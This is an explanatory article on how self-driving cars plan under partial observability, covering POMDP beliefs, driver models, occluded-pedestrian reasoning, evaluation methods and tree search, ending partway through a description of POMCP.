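# Model-based and learned decision making for self-driving cars that cannot see everything

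## The decision problem and the two ways to solve it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Engineers have traditionally built that software in stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds (lidar measures distance with laser light). Prediction estimates where those objects will move, planning chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

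A self-driving car has to plan even though its sensors do not reveal everything that matters for the decision, a condition called partial observability. A parked van can hide a child, and no sensor measures whether the driver in the next lane means to turn. Engineers handle this in two broad ways. They can give the car an explicit probabilistic model of other road users and have it reason with that model, or they can train a neural network on driving data to produce the action. Many working systems combine the two.

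### What the sensors do not reveal

*Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Hubmann's doctoral thesis at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, separates five unknowns in city traffic. The first is the route another driver intends to take, such as straight on or right at the next junction. The second is driving style, since two drivers taking the same route may brake at different times for the turn. The third is interaction, because whether a driver yields may depend on what the self-driving car does first. The fourth is error in the car's own measurements of position and speed. The fifth is occlusion, in which an object blocks the sensors' view of part of the road or pavement, so the car cannot tell whether anyone is there.

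Some of these unknowns are easier to resolve than others. A car that is about to turn usually slows and drifts toward one side of its lane, so watching it for a second or two reveals a good deal about its route. A person behind a van may give no sign until they step out. Better sensors help with measurement error, and Waymo argues for combining cameras, lidar and radar partly because radar works through rain and fog. But better sensors help much less with a person hidden behind a van. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." He was arguing against camera-only cars, but the remark applies even more to an occluded pedestrian.

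### A person between stopped vehicles

Suppose a car drives at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) past a row of stopped vehicles, and a person steps out of a gap in the row. The vehicles hide the person until the car is 6 m from their path. The car reacts in 0.2 s and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The person is in front of the car when it reaches their path.

During the reaction time the car covers 11.2 × 0.2 = 2.24 m, which leaves 3.76 m for braking. A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a over a distance d ends at a speed u, where u² = v² − 2ad. Here that gives

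u² = 11.2² − 2 × 7 × 3.76 ≈ 72.8, so u ≈ 8.5 m/s.

The car hits the person at about 19 mph. It would have needed 11.2 m to stop from 25 mph, nearly twice the distance it had.

The speed at which it would just have stopped follows from setting the reaction distance plus the braking distance equal to 6 m:

0.2v + v²/14 = 6, so v ≈ 7.9 m/s, or 17.6 mph.

Even with no reaction time, the faster car would still have struck the person at about 6.4 m/s (14 mph). The speed the car chose earlier, while the person was hidden, determines the outcome. A small reduction in that speed lowers the impact speed by a larger amount, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Starting at 20 mph instead of 25 cuts the impact speed from 19 mph to about 10.

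Slowing from 11.2 m/s to 7.9 m/s adds 1.9 s to every 50 m. On nearly every pass nobody steps out, so the delay has no visible benefit. A car that crept past every parked vehicle in a city would soon be a nuisance, and Hubmann notes that overly cautious cars frustrate the drivers around them or fail to move at all. Before it can see whether anyone is there, the car therefore needs some way to weigh a small chance of hitting someone against a near-certain but small delay.

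### The problem in mathematical form

The standard tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions made without full knowledge of the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, define the parts of a POMDP as follows, and the last column applies them to the row of stopped vehicles.

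| Part | Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | s, in a set S | Everything about the scene that matters for the decision | The car's position and speed; whether a person is in the gap and about to step out |
| Actions | a, in a set A | What the car can do in one time step | Hold speed, slow down, brake hard |
| Observations | o, in a set Ω | What the sensors deliver after each step | A row of vehicles and a clear lane; perhaps, later, a person 6 m ahead |
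| Transition model | T | The probability of each next state s′, given s and a | How the car slows; how likely the person is to walk |
| Observation model | O | The probability of each observation o′, given the new state s′ and a | A person in the gap stays invisible until the car is 6 m away |
| Reward | R(s, a) | A number that scores action a in state s | A large penalty for a collision, a small one for delay |
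| Discount | γ, from 0 to 1 | The weight of each step relative to the step before | At γ = 0.95, a penalty ten steps ahead counts about 60% |

The car cannot observe s, so it cannot look up the best action for s. It can instead keep a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states of the traffic scene, given everything observed so far. b(s) is the probability that the true state is s. Bayes' rule combines the old belief, the last action and the new observation into a new belief. Lauri and colleagues stress that the belief is a "sufficient statistic" of the history, which means that a car with the right belief can discard all earlier observations and actions without making its decisions any worse.

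The value of an action under a belief is then

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | b, a) V(b′).

The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the car might be in. The second sum covers future reward. For each observation o′ that might come next, it multiplies the probability of that observation, P(o′ | b, a), by V(b′), the value of acting as well as possible from the belief b′ that the observation would produce. V(b) is the largest Q(b, a) over all actions, and the best action is the one that attains it.

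In a crude version of this for the example, let p be the probability that someone steps out as the car passes, C the penalty for hitting them at 8.5 m/s, and D the penalty for the delay. Holding 25 mph carries an average penalty of pC and slowing to 17.6 mph carries a penalty of D, so slowing is better whenever p is greater than D/C. If the designers rate the collision as a million times worse than the delay, a chance of more than one in a million is enough to justify slowing down. Whoever writes the reward has to choose that ratio, which is a judgement about acceptable risk.

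The crude version leaves out the second sum, so it ignores the value of gathering information. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a vehicle at a junction without signals, which may get across sooner if it first slows down to learn what the pedestrians and other drivers intend. Similarly, a car beside the row of stopped vehicles can see into each gap a little earlier if it moves half a metre away from them. A planner that computes Q properly will find such moves without a separate rule for gathering information, because they lead to beliefs with higher value.

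Two systems can both use a POMDP but treat entirely different things as unknown. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives the possible pedestrian behind an obstacle a hidden variable that is 1 if the person exists and 0 if not, and also treats the person's motion and behaviour as hidden. In *HyPlan* (2025), each road user's goal is hidden, but the car observes their positions without error unless something occludes them. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the carmaker Li Auto. The planner's belief, as the paper defines it, covers the future paths of other road users but has no variable for whether an undetected person exists. Such a planner could handle an ambiguous turn very well and still pass the stopped vehicles at full speed. Judging a POMDP planner therefore requires knowing what its states contain.

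### Computing the belief, or leaving it to a network

A model-based planner uses an explicit model to predict what other road users will do and searches for a good action. A full version has every part in the table above, computes b explicitly at each step, and compares actions by simulating possible futures. A rule-based planner is similar but simpler, with hand-written predictions and scoring that usually don't use probabilities. For example, it might assume that every vehicle keeps its speed, and drive slowly beside parked cars because an engineer wrote a rule for that.

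A learned policy is a neural network trained to map observations to a driving action or trajectory (a path with a speed at each point). It can be trained by copying recorded human driving or by trial and error in simulation. It faces the same decision problem. For example, *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which trains such a network, first formulates driving as a POMDP whose unobserved state includes other drivers' intentions and occluded road. The network takes in one forward camera image and 125 numbers from lidar and the car's own motion, and it outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake.

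An engineer cannot point to the belief in such a network. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states that an agent without access to the state must base its actions on the history of observations and actions. Suppose two cars approach the same row of vehicles and receive identical camera images, but two seconds earlier one of them glimpsed a person walking in between the vehicles. The right speeds for the two cars differ, yet a network that takes only the latest image must give both the same answer. A network with memory can tell the two cases apart, and if it does so correctly in all such cases, it has in effect learned to carry the belief in its internal numbers. Training rewards good actions or resemblance to recorded ones, but never directly rewards a correct probability that someone is in the gap, so engineers have to test whether the network has learned the belief.

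An open belief helps anyone who must explain a crash, because they can see, for example, that the planner put the chance of a pedestrian at one in ten thousand, and ask why. Its weakness is that someone must supply T and O, which the equations take as given. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers and Krale, 2026) gives the example of a car reading a traffic light by camera. A complete observation model would have to assign a probability to every possible image of the light, including images spoiled by weather or occlusion, and nobody can write such a model down. Planners avoid the problem by working from the list of objects that perception produces, so they inherit its errors. If the model of pedestrians is also wrong, the belief will still give precise probabilities, but they will be incorrect.

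A learned policy needs no hand-written model, and it can pick up regularities that no engineer thought to include. In *A survey of decision-making and planning methods for self-driving vehicles*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that data-driven methods adapt well to complex traffic but need a lot of labelled data and make decisions that are hard to interpret or guarantee. They criticize "knowledge-driven" methods, in which they include POMDPs, for accumulating rules and making the car too conservative. Part of this criticism applies more to rule-based planners than to probabilistic ones. In Hubmann's simulations, the POMDP planner drove less cautiously than planners that had to avoid every predicted movement of the other cars at once, because it accounted for the information it would gain before having to commit to an action.

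Researchers have tried both approaches for dealing with hidden road users. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) lists POMDPs that place imagined road users, called "phantom objects", behind obstacles, and networks trained to copy how human drivers treat occluded places.

### Most systems lie in between

Few systems are purely model-based or purely learned. Jin and colleagues' planner searches explicitly over nine candidate manoeuvres with an 8-second horizon, but its belief comes from a neural network that predicts several possible trajectories for each road user. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) trains a network to produce a risk map that already averages over the people who might be hidden, then passes the map to a planner.

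The label "end-to-end" can mislead for the same reason. An end-to-end model is a learned system trained as a whole from raw sensor data to a driving plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that many influential end-to-end models keep recognisable intermediate parts, such as a top-down map of the scene or a list of objects, and are end-to-end because all their parts are trained toward the final plan.

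Companies differ in how much they rely on end-to-end learning. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, describes a single network in which the training signal runs from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is also trained end to end but produces explicit objects and road layout along the way, and a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory the network generates. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a safety-certified conventional one. In *AI alignment*, the trucking company Aurora describes a design in which one part proposes many possible behaviours and another ranks them. Aurora expects that systems sold as end-to-end will turn out not to be so in practice.

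These are all companies describing their own products. Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. That claim is informative because Waymo has the most driverless experience, but as Axios pointed out, it also supports a standard that Waymo's rivals would struggle to reach.

Whether a system is model-based or learned, some part of it has to allow for a pedestrian whom the sensors have not detected. That part can be a model, a network or a rule. A safety layer that checks a plan only against the objects that perception has detected will approve driving past the stopped vehicles at 25 mph, because those objects don't include the pedestrian hidden in the gap.

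### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

There are two basic ways to test these planners. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recording of real traffic and produces a plan, which the tester compares with what the human driver did. The recorded traffic does not respond to the plan, and Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the car follows the plan, so a small error changes the car's position and what it observes next, and the planner has to plan from that new situation.

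Some tests fall between these. A simulator may let the plan move the car while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, without braking or giving way in response. Guan and colleagues want results from these non-reactive tests kept separate from results in which the other traffic responds.

Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can be a poor guide to driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven learned planners and compares each one's average distance from the recorded human path with its closed-loop driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other faults. The planner closest to the human path, at 0.73 m, had the second-worst driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from chance with seven planners. A reliable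 measure would have come out near −1, since less error should mean better driving. A newer kind of score, which checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners, where +1 would be perfect, though both samples are very small. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, and nothing about the scene, could match the best open-loop results on a widely used set of recordings.

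Hubmann uses "open-loop" and "closed-loop" differently, to describe kinds of planning. Open-loop planning commits to one trajectory without regard to what the car will observe later, while closed-loop planning prepares different reactions to different future observations. A planner that is closed-loop in this sense can still undergo an open-loop test.

An open-loop score can be badly misleading in the case of the row of stopped vehicles. Suppose a human driver was recorded passing the row at 25 mph and nobody stepped out. A planner that holds 25 mph matches the recording exactly. A planner that drives at 17.6 mph is almost 10 m behind the human driver after three seconds, so a distance-based score penalizes it heavily, even though the lower speed would have let it stop if someone had stepped out. A closed-loop test can reverse that ranking, but only if the simulation includes a person stepping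 out of the gap, because otherwise the faster planner wins there too.

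## Modelling other road users and updating a belief

Anyone building a model-based planner must first supply its transition and observation models. The car's response to its brakes is easy to model, but other people's behaviour is much harder.

### Choosing a driver model

The simplest driver models assume that every vehicle holds its speed or its acceleration. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) adds a response to the vehicle ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

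a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and Δv is the speed at which the driver is closing on it. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes, and the driver accelerates until reaching the desired speed v₀. In traffic the driver compares s with a desired gap s\*, and brakes when s is much smaller. The desired gap grows with speed, and grows further when the driver is closing in. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) used the values below for three types of freeway driver.

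| Parameter | Symbol | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | v₀ | 27.8 m/s | 33.3 m/s | 38.9 m/s |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | T | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Gap when stationary | s₀ | 4 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| Maximum acceleration | a | 0.8 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | b | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

Suppose each of these drivers is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m behind a vehicle that is also doing 25 m/s. According to the formula, the timid driver brakes at 1.2 m/s², the normal driver brakes at 0.4 m/s², and the aggressive driver speeds up at 0.9 m/s². A self-driving car that measures another driver's speed for a few seconds can therefore infer something about that driver's style.

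IDM drivers never run into the vehicle ahead. When stopping in time would take more than comfortable braking, they brake harder than strictly necessary until the situation is under control. This suits the study of traffic jams but leaves out distracted drivers who brake too late. The IDM also covers only one lane, so Sunberg and Kochenderfer add a second formula, MOBIL, for lane changes. A MOBIL driver changes lanes when the gain in their own acceleration, plus a "politeness" factor times the effect on the drivers behind, exceeds a threshold. The lane change must also not force the new follower to brake too hard.

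In a POMDP, these parameters can be part of the hidden state. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) instead estimates how cooperative each driver is, and can start with all values equally likely. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) treats a driver's intention as one of a fixed set of options, and has the car act partly to find out which one it is.

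A neural network can replace the formula. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving*, argue that hidden states with a fixed meaning, such as a route or a level of cooperation, are too restrictive for complex traffic. Their network takes in a map and the recent movements of nearby road users. For each road user, it predicts six possible trajectories over the next eight seconds and the probability of each. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, note that such predictors are good at finding the most likely future but struggle with rare events, and often leave out road users who emerge from hidden areas.

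### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts the next state by carrying every possible state forward through the transition model. The factor in front of it corrects that prediction by giving more weight to states that make the new observation o′ likely. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

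With only two possibilities it is easier to work with odds. Suppose the chance that someone steps out of a given gap between the stopped vehicles as the car passes is 1 in 100,000. The car then notices signs of school drop-off, such as children with bags on the pavement. Suppose these signs are 100 times likelier when someone is about to step out than when nobody is. The odds become

(1 / 99,999) × 100 ≈ 1 / 1,000,

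so the chance is now about 1 in 1,000. These figures are illustrative. If slowing down is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds D/C, and the designers rate a collision 10,000 times worse than the delay, the car should hold 25 mph before it notices the signs and slow down afterwards.

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again only if it adds new information. A school-zone sign and a child with a satchel are both evidence of the same school, so counting each at full strength makes the belief too high.

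Real traffic has too many possible states to list, so planners approximate the update. Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, use an interacting multiple model filter. It assumes that each driver is following one of two motion models, constant speed or constant acceleration, and may switch between them. For each model it runs a Kalman filter, which tracks a best estimate of position and speed together with the uncertainty in it. Every 0.25 s it goes through three steps:

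1. Mixing. The filter blends the two previous estimates, to allow for the chance that the driver has just switched from one model to the other.
2. Filtering. Each Kalman filter predicts the next measurement and corrects its estimate when the measurement arrives.
3. Combining. The model that predicted the measurement better gains probability, and a weighted average of the two estimates describes the vehicle.

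This is quick, but it only works for a few simple models. A particle filter can handle almost any model, including the IDM with unknown parameters. It represents the belief as many weighted guesses, called particles. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's version, each particle is a guess at one driver's parameters. At each step the filter draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, so it tends to copy the likely guesses and drop the unlikely ones. It then moves each particle forward using the IDM, MOBIL and random noise, and reweights it by how closely its predicted speed matches the real one. A particle that predicts the wrong lane keeps only 5% of its weight.

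The three drivers in the table can serve as the three particles in a filter. Without noise, their predicted speeds after one step of 0.75 s are 24.1, 24.7 and 25.7 m/s. If the real driver is then travelling at 24.9 m/s, Sunberg and Kochenderfer's weighting formula gives the timid particle no weight, the normal particle about 74% and the aggressive particle about 26%.

The real filter used 2,000 particles to estimate a single "aggressiveness" value per driver, and 5,000 to estimate all of a driver's parameters jointly. Even these are too few to represent rare events reliably. If 2,000 particles represented the gap between the stopped vehicles, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pedestrian there would put a pedestrian in two particles on average. A 1 in 100,000 chance would usually put one in none, and the planner would behave as if nobody could step out. A builder can avoid this by storing the chance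 as a separate number, or by including more particles with a pedestrian and giving each a smaller weight.

### What inference adds

Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured how much it helps to infer other drivers' styles. In their simulation, the car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 m. Because their driver models rule out crashes, they counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or dropped below 15 m/s. All the planners used the same basic tree search, which simulates possible futures to find a good action, and they differed mainly in how they treated other drivers.

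A planner that assumed every driver was normal usually reached the target lane but caused many unsafe situations. A second planner treated each driver's style as new random noise at every step, so it could not learn a driver's style from observation. It could be made very safe, but it reached the lane in at most 80% of runs. A third planner inferred each driver's style and tracked the remaining uncertainty during its search. Compared with the other two, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. Each result came from 5,000 runs.

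The best way to use the inferred driving styles depended on whether driving habits were correlated. When drivers who followed closely also accelerated hard and cut in, the planner could infer the other habits from observing one. A planner that used only its average estimate of each driver then did almost as well as one that knew every driver's parameters. When the habits were independent, a lot of uncertainty remained, and planners did better if they accounted for it throughout the search.

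The simulations favoured inference, because the drivers followed the same formulas that the filter used and the car measured every position and speed exactly. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the main weakness of their study.

Huang and colleagues replaced the filter with a network with memory. At each step, the network combines its previous internal belief about a road user with the new observation and, in one version, the car's own planned movement. They trained the predictor on 20,000 recorded scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They then trained the belief update in a simulator on 2,000 scenarios from the training set, comparing each prediction with what the road user did next.

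In 200 test scenarios, the planner succeeded 98% of the time with the belief update and 94% without it. The update made the predicted trajectories only slightly more accurate, reducing the average error of the best of the six from 0.847 to 0.829. But the predictions became much steadier, and the measure of how much they changed from one moment to the next fell from 1.712 to 0.570. The trajectory the network rated most likely was the closest to the truth 32% of the time, up from 27% without the update.

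This gain of four percentage points is modest. It amounts to eight scenarios out of 200, and a car that simply followed the IDM already succeeded in 91%. The version with memory also had extra training in the simulator, so memory may not account for the whole gain. Even after the improvement, the most likely trajectory was the wrong choice about two times in three.

### Representing people who may be hidden

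None of this helps with a person the car has never detected. Huang and colleagues' network keeps its last belief about someone who disappears from view, but it must detect them first. To account for undetected people, a planner can place imagined, or phantom, road users at the edge of an occluded area.

Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, place phantom pedestrians near occluded crosswalks and bus stops. If one appears, it walks into the road at 1.25 m/s. At each simulated step, the probability that it appears is

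K(1 − d/D) + u/L, up to a maximum of 1.

The first part depends on the phantom's distance d from a risky spot, such as a crosswalk or a school. The probability is K at the spot and falls to zero at distance D from it. The second part depends on how much the car's view grows. If the car sees u metres further along the hidden path, and one person is expected in every L metres, the chance of finding someone is u/L.

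L sets how often the planner predicts an encounter with a person. For the chance of finding a pedestrian in one newly visible metre to be 1 in 100,000, L would have to be 100 km. If a designer picks 100 m because it sounds reasonable, the planner's estimate of that chance is 1,000 times higher.

The probability can also respond to what the car sees. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the visible cars and pedestrians and uses it to control speed. In simulation, the controller was safer and more comfortable than several baselines. *Traffic Mirror-Aware POMDP Behavior Planning for Autonomous Urban Driving* (Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues) uses evidence from roadside mirrors, but it adds a correction to the probability, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply the odds. If the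 detector is 60% confident that someone is approaching, the formula adds 0.46, which turns a probability of 1 in 100,000 into almost an even chance. If that confidence means the image is 1.5 times more likely when someone is there than when no one is, Bayes' rule gives only 1.5 in 100,000.

Seeing nobody lowers the chance that someone is there only if the car could have seen them. While a van hides the whole gap, an empty camera image is equally likely whether or not someone is there, so the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. If the car then reaches a point where it would have a 50% chance of seeing a person waiting in the gap, and it sees nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to about 1 in 2,000.

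A particle filter can wrongly rule out a hidden pedestrian. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, each particle either contains a pedestrian or does not. The filter moves the imagined pedestrians forward, and some of them walk into view. When the car sees nobody, those particles lose their weight, even though a real person might still be standing behind the obstacle. In one simulated run, the belief that a pedestrian was there decayed to zero, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian. The remedy was to return each imagined pedestrian to its starting point for as long as that point remained hidden. A motion model in which people often stand still would have much the same effect.

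The same paper tested how much the starting belief matters, with 600 simulated runs for each value:

| Starting belief that a pedestrian is there | Collision rate | Average time to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The test scenarios all involved a pedestrian, so the results were bound to favour a higher starting belief. On a real street, almost every gap is empty, and a starting belief of 0.8 would make the car slow down unnecessarily at nearly every one. The paper suggests that a vision-language model, a network that interprets both images and text, could set the starting belief from the scene, for example by raising it when a bus is stopped at a crosswalk.

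Networks can also learn directly who is likely to be in a hidden area. One clue is how other people behave. A car that brakes sharply before a crosswalk may be reacting to a pedestrian whom only its driver can see. *Scene Informer* (2023) scatters points over an occluded area and predicts the probability that each point is occupied, along with several trajectories that a road user there might follow. In *Don't double it* (2026), Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues found that Scene Informer often reported the same hidden road user many times. Its average precision was 0.0184, so only about one in 54 of the points it marked as occupied was actually occupied.

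The training was part of the cause, because it penalised a missed road user far more than a false alarm and gave no credit for a prediction that was slightly off. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead match each real road user to a single predicted point, which may be slightly off, and train the network to label the other points empty. Their network also distinguishes cars, pedestrians and bicycles. Under the heaviest occlusion, with a tolerance of 2 m, it scored 0.28 against the earlier network's 0.18, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. That is still a low score, and in one example both networks completely missed a hidden car that they had never observed.

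Low precision is not always a problem for a planner. A 1 in 54 chance that someone is there is far more than enough to justify slowing down, even though it is too low to report a detection. The planner needs the probabilities to be accurate, meaning that someone is there in about 1% of the places where the network gives a probability of 1%. Neither of those two scores measures this accuracy.

### How the models go wrong

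Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested how a planner performs with the wrong parameters by changing how much the simulated drivers varied while leaving the planner's model of them unchanged. Performance dropped substantially when the drivers varied more than in the planner's model, but barely dropped when they varied less. They conclude that builders should assume a wider range of drivers than they expect the car to meet.

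The form of the model can also be wrong. Bouton and colleagues deliberately tested their planner in traffic that followed the IDM, which neither of its two motion models matches. The planner completed all 1,000 right turns, and was faster than a rule that waited for a gap of 4.5 s. On left turns it collided in 0.2% of runs. The rule never collided, but they had tuned it to avoid collisions in that traffic. The test cannot separate the effect of the wrong model from that of an imperfect search.

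A planner becomes overconfident when it ignores unlikely futures. When Huang and colleagues' planner considered only the most likely trajectory of each road user, its success rate fell from 98% to 94%. Their standard planner calculated collision risk using only trajectories with a probability of at least 0.15. In their tests, this worked as well as considering every trajectory, but the same cut-off would ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance that a pedestrian steps out.

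Some models assume that other drivers do not respond to anyone. *Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Behavior Prediction in Urban Environments* (2018) gives the example of a car that slows down before a junction because the vehicle ahead is slow. A model that ignores the vehicle ahead may predict that the car is about to turn. Ignoring the self-driving car's own influence on others causes a different problem. In dense traffic, a planner may never merge if it assumes that nobody will make room, but it may cause a crash if it overestimates how readily others will give way. Huang and colleagues found only a slight benefit from including the self-driving car's plan in the belief update, but the other vehicles in their simulator reacted only in basic ways, such as by not running into the car from behind.

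If a planner treats phantoms as too likely, the car may never move. Zhang and colleagues compared their planner, which gives phantoms a probability of appearing, with one that assumed a phantom would always emerge at the maximum allowed speed. At an occluded crosswalk and at a bus stop, the car using the second planner stopped and never continued, even after the real pedestrians had crossed. With the first planner, the car crept forward until it could see, then drove on. The first planner also reduced the risk of freezing by making the penalty for hitting a phantom a tenth of the penalty for hitting a real person. In the calculation of collision risk, this has the same effect as making every phantom ten times less likely, so anyone judging such a system has to check the penalty as well as the probability. Planners that prepare for every possible hidden road user don't use appearance probabilities.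 Nyberg and colleagues make theirs less cautious by tracking where a hidden road user could still be, given what the car has already seen.

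## Choosing an action by searching over possible futures

A belief gives the probability that someone will step out, but the car still has to choose a speed. With one gap between the stopped vehicles, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to choose between two speeds. Search algorithms do similar arithmetic for long sequences of actions.

### The expected cost of passing a gap

Suppose the car can either hold 11.2 m/s or slow to 7.9 m/s, from which it can just stop in time, for the 30 m around the gap. Leaving out the time spent braking and speeding up again, slowing costs

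30/7.9 − 30/11.2 ≈ 1.1 s.

Suppose also that the designers treat a collision as equal to 100,000 s of delay. As before, slowing is the better choice once p, the chance that someone steps out, exceeds the delay from slowing divided by the delay equivalent to a collision. Here that threshold is about 1.1 in 100,000.

On the ordinary street, p is 1 in 100,000. Holding speed then costs 1.0 s on average, slightly less than slowing, so the car stays at 25 mph. At school drop-off, p is 1 in 1,000. Holding speed now costs 100 s on average, and the car slows down. The decision on the ordinary street is close, and a different value for the collision can reverse it:

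| Value of a collision | Slow if the chance exceeds | Ordinary street | School drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 s | 1.1 in 1,000 | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| 10,000 s | 1.1 in 10,000 | Hold speed | Slow down |
| 100,000 s | 1.1 in 100,000 | Hold speed | Slow down |
| 1,000,000 s | 1.1 in 1,000,000 | Slow down | Slow down |

These are all round numbers, and 100,000 s is too low for real use. It is about 28 hours, so if an hour of delay is worth $20, the price of hitting a person at 19 mph is about $560. A price of $1 million would equal 180 million seconds and lower the threshold to about 1 in 160 million. The chance assumed for the ordinary street is probably too high. If a car passed 200 such gaps a day at 1 in 100,000 each, someone would step out in front of it about every 500 days. A designer would need realistic figures for both before relying on the answer.

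### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Plotting average reward against p gives a straight line for each of the two actions. The best achievable value at each p is the higher of the two lines, which cross at the threshold. Exact POMDP solvers extend this idea to every possible belief, as Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024) explain in *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*. The best value at each belief is then the maximum of a finite set of linear functions, called α-vectors.

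This set grows extremely fast with the horizon (how far ahead the plan looks) because a plan must state what to do after every possible observation. If one horizon needs N linear functions, a horizon one step longer may need up to |A| × N^|Ω|, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. With two actions and two observations, the maximum is 2 functions at one step, 8 at two, 128 at three, 32,768 at four and more than 2 billion at five. A solver can discard functions that are never the highest, but it must first identify them.

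The number of states also grows quickly. If each of 20 gaps may or may not hide a person, there are more than a million combinations, before counting the routes and driving styles of other drivers. Researchers call the growth with the number of states the "curse of dimensionality" and the growth with the horizon the "curse of history".

### Searching from the current belief

A car does not need a plan for every belief it might ever hold. Online planners search only from the current belief, look a few seconds ahead, and try out a sample of the possible futures. They arrange these futures in a belief tree. The root is the current belief, and the tree branches first by action and then by observation, with each observation leading to a new belief. A typical search works as follows:

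1. Sample a state from the belief. In one simulation there may be a person in the gap, and in another there may be nobody.
2. Choose an action, and use the transition and observation models to simulate what happens and what the sensors would report. Follow the matching branch of the tree and repeat.
3. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it, and estimate the remaining reward with a quick method, such as assuming that the car holds its speed from then on.
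4. Back up the result, which means adding the reward to the running average of every action along the path.
5. When time runs out, take the action with the best value at the root. Update the belief with the next real observation, and search again.

POMCP, short for partially observable Monte Carlo planning, follows these steps closely. As Taş, Hauser and Lauer (2021), in *Efficient Sampling in POMDPs with Lipschitz Bandits for Motion Planning*, describe it, each simulation follows a single sampled state. To divide its effort among the actions, POMCP picks the one with the largest

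Q̂(b, a) + c √(log N / n).

Q̂ is the average reward of action a so far, n is the number of times the search has tried a from this belief, and N is the total number of tries for all actions. The second term is a bonus that is larger for actions the search has tried less often. The constant c sets how much the search explores. After 1,000 simulations, an action with 100 tries gets a bonus of 0.26c, and one with 900 tries gets 0.09c.

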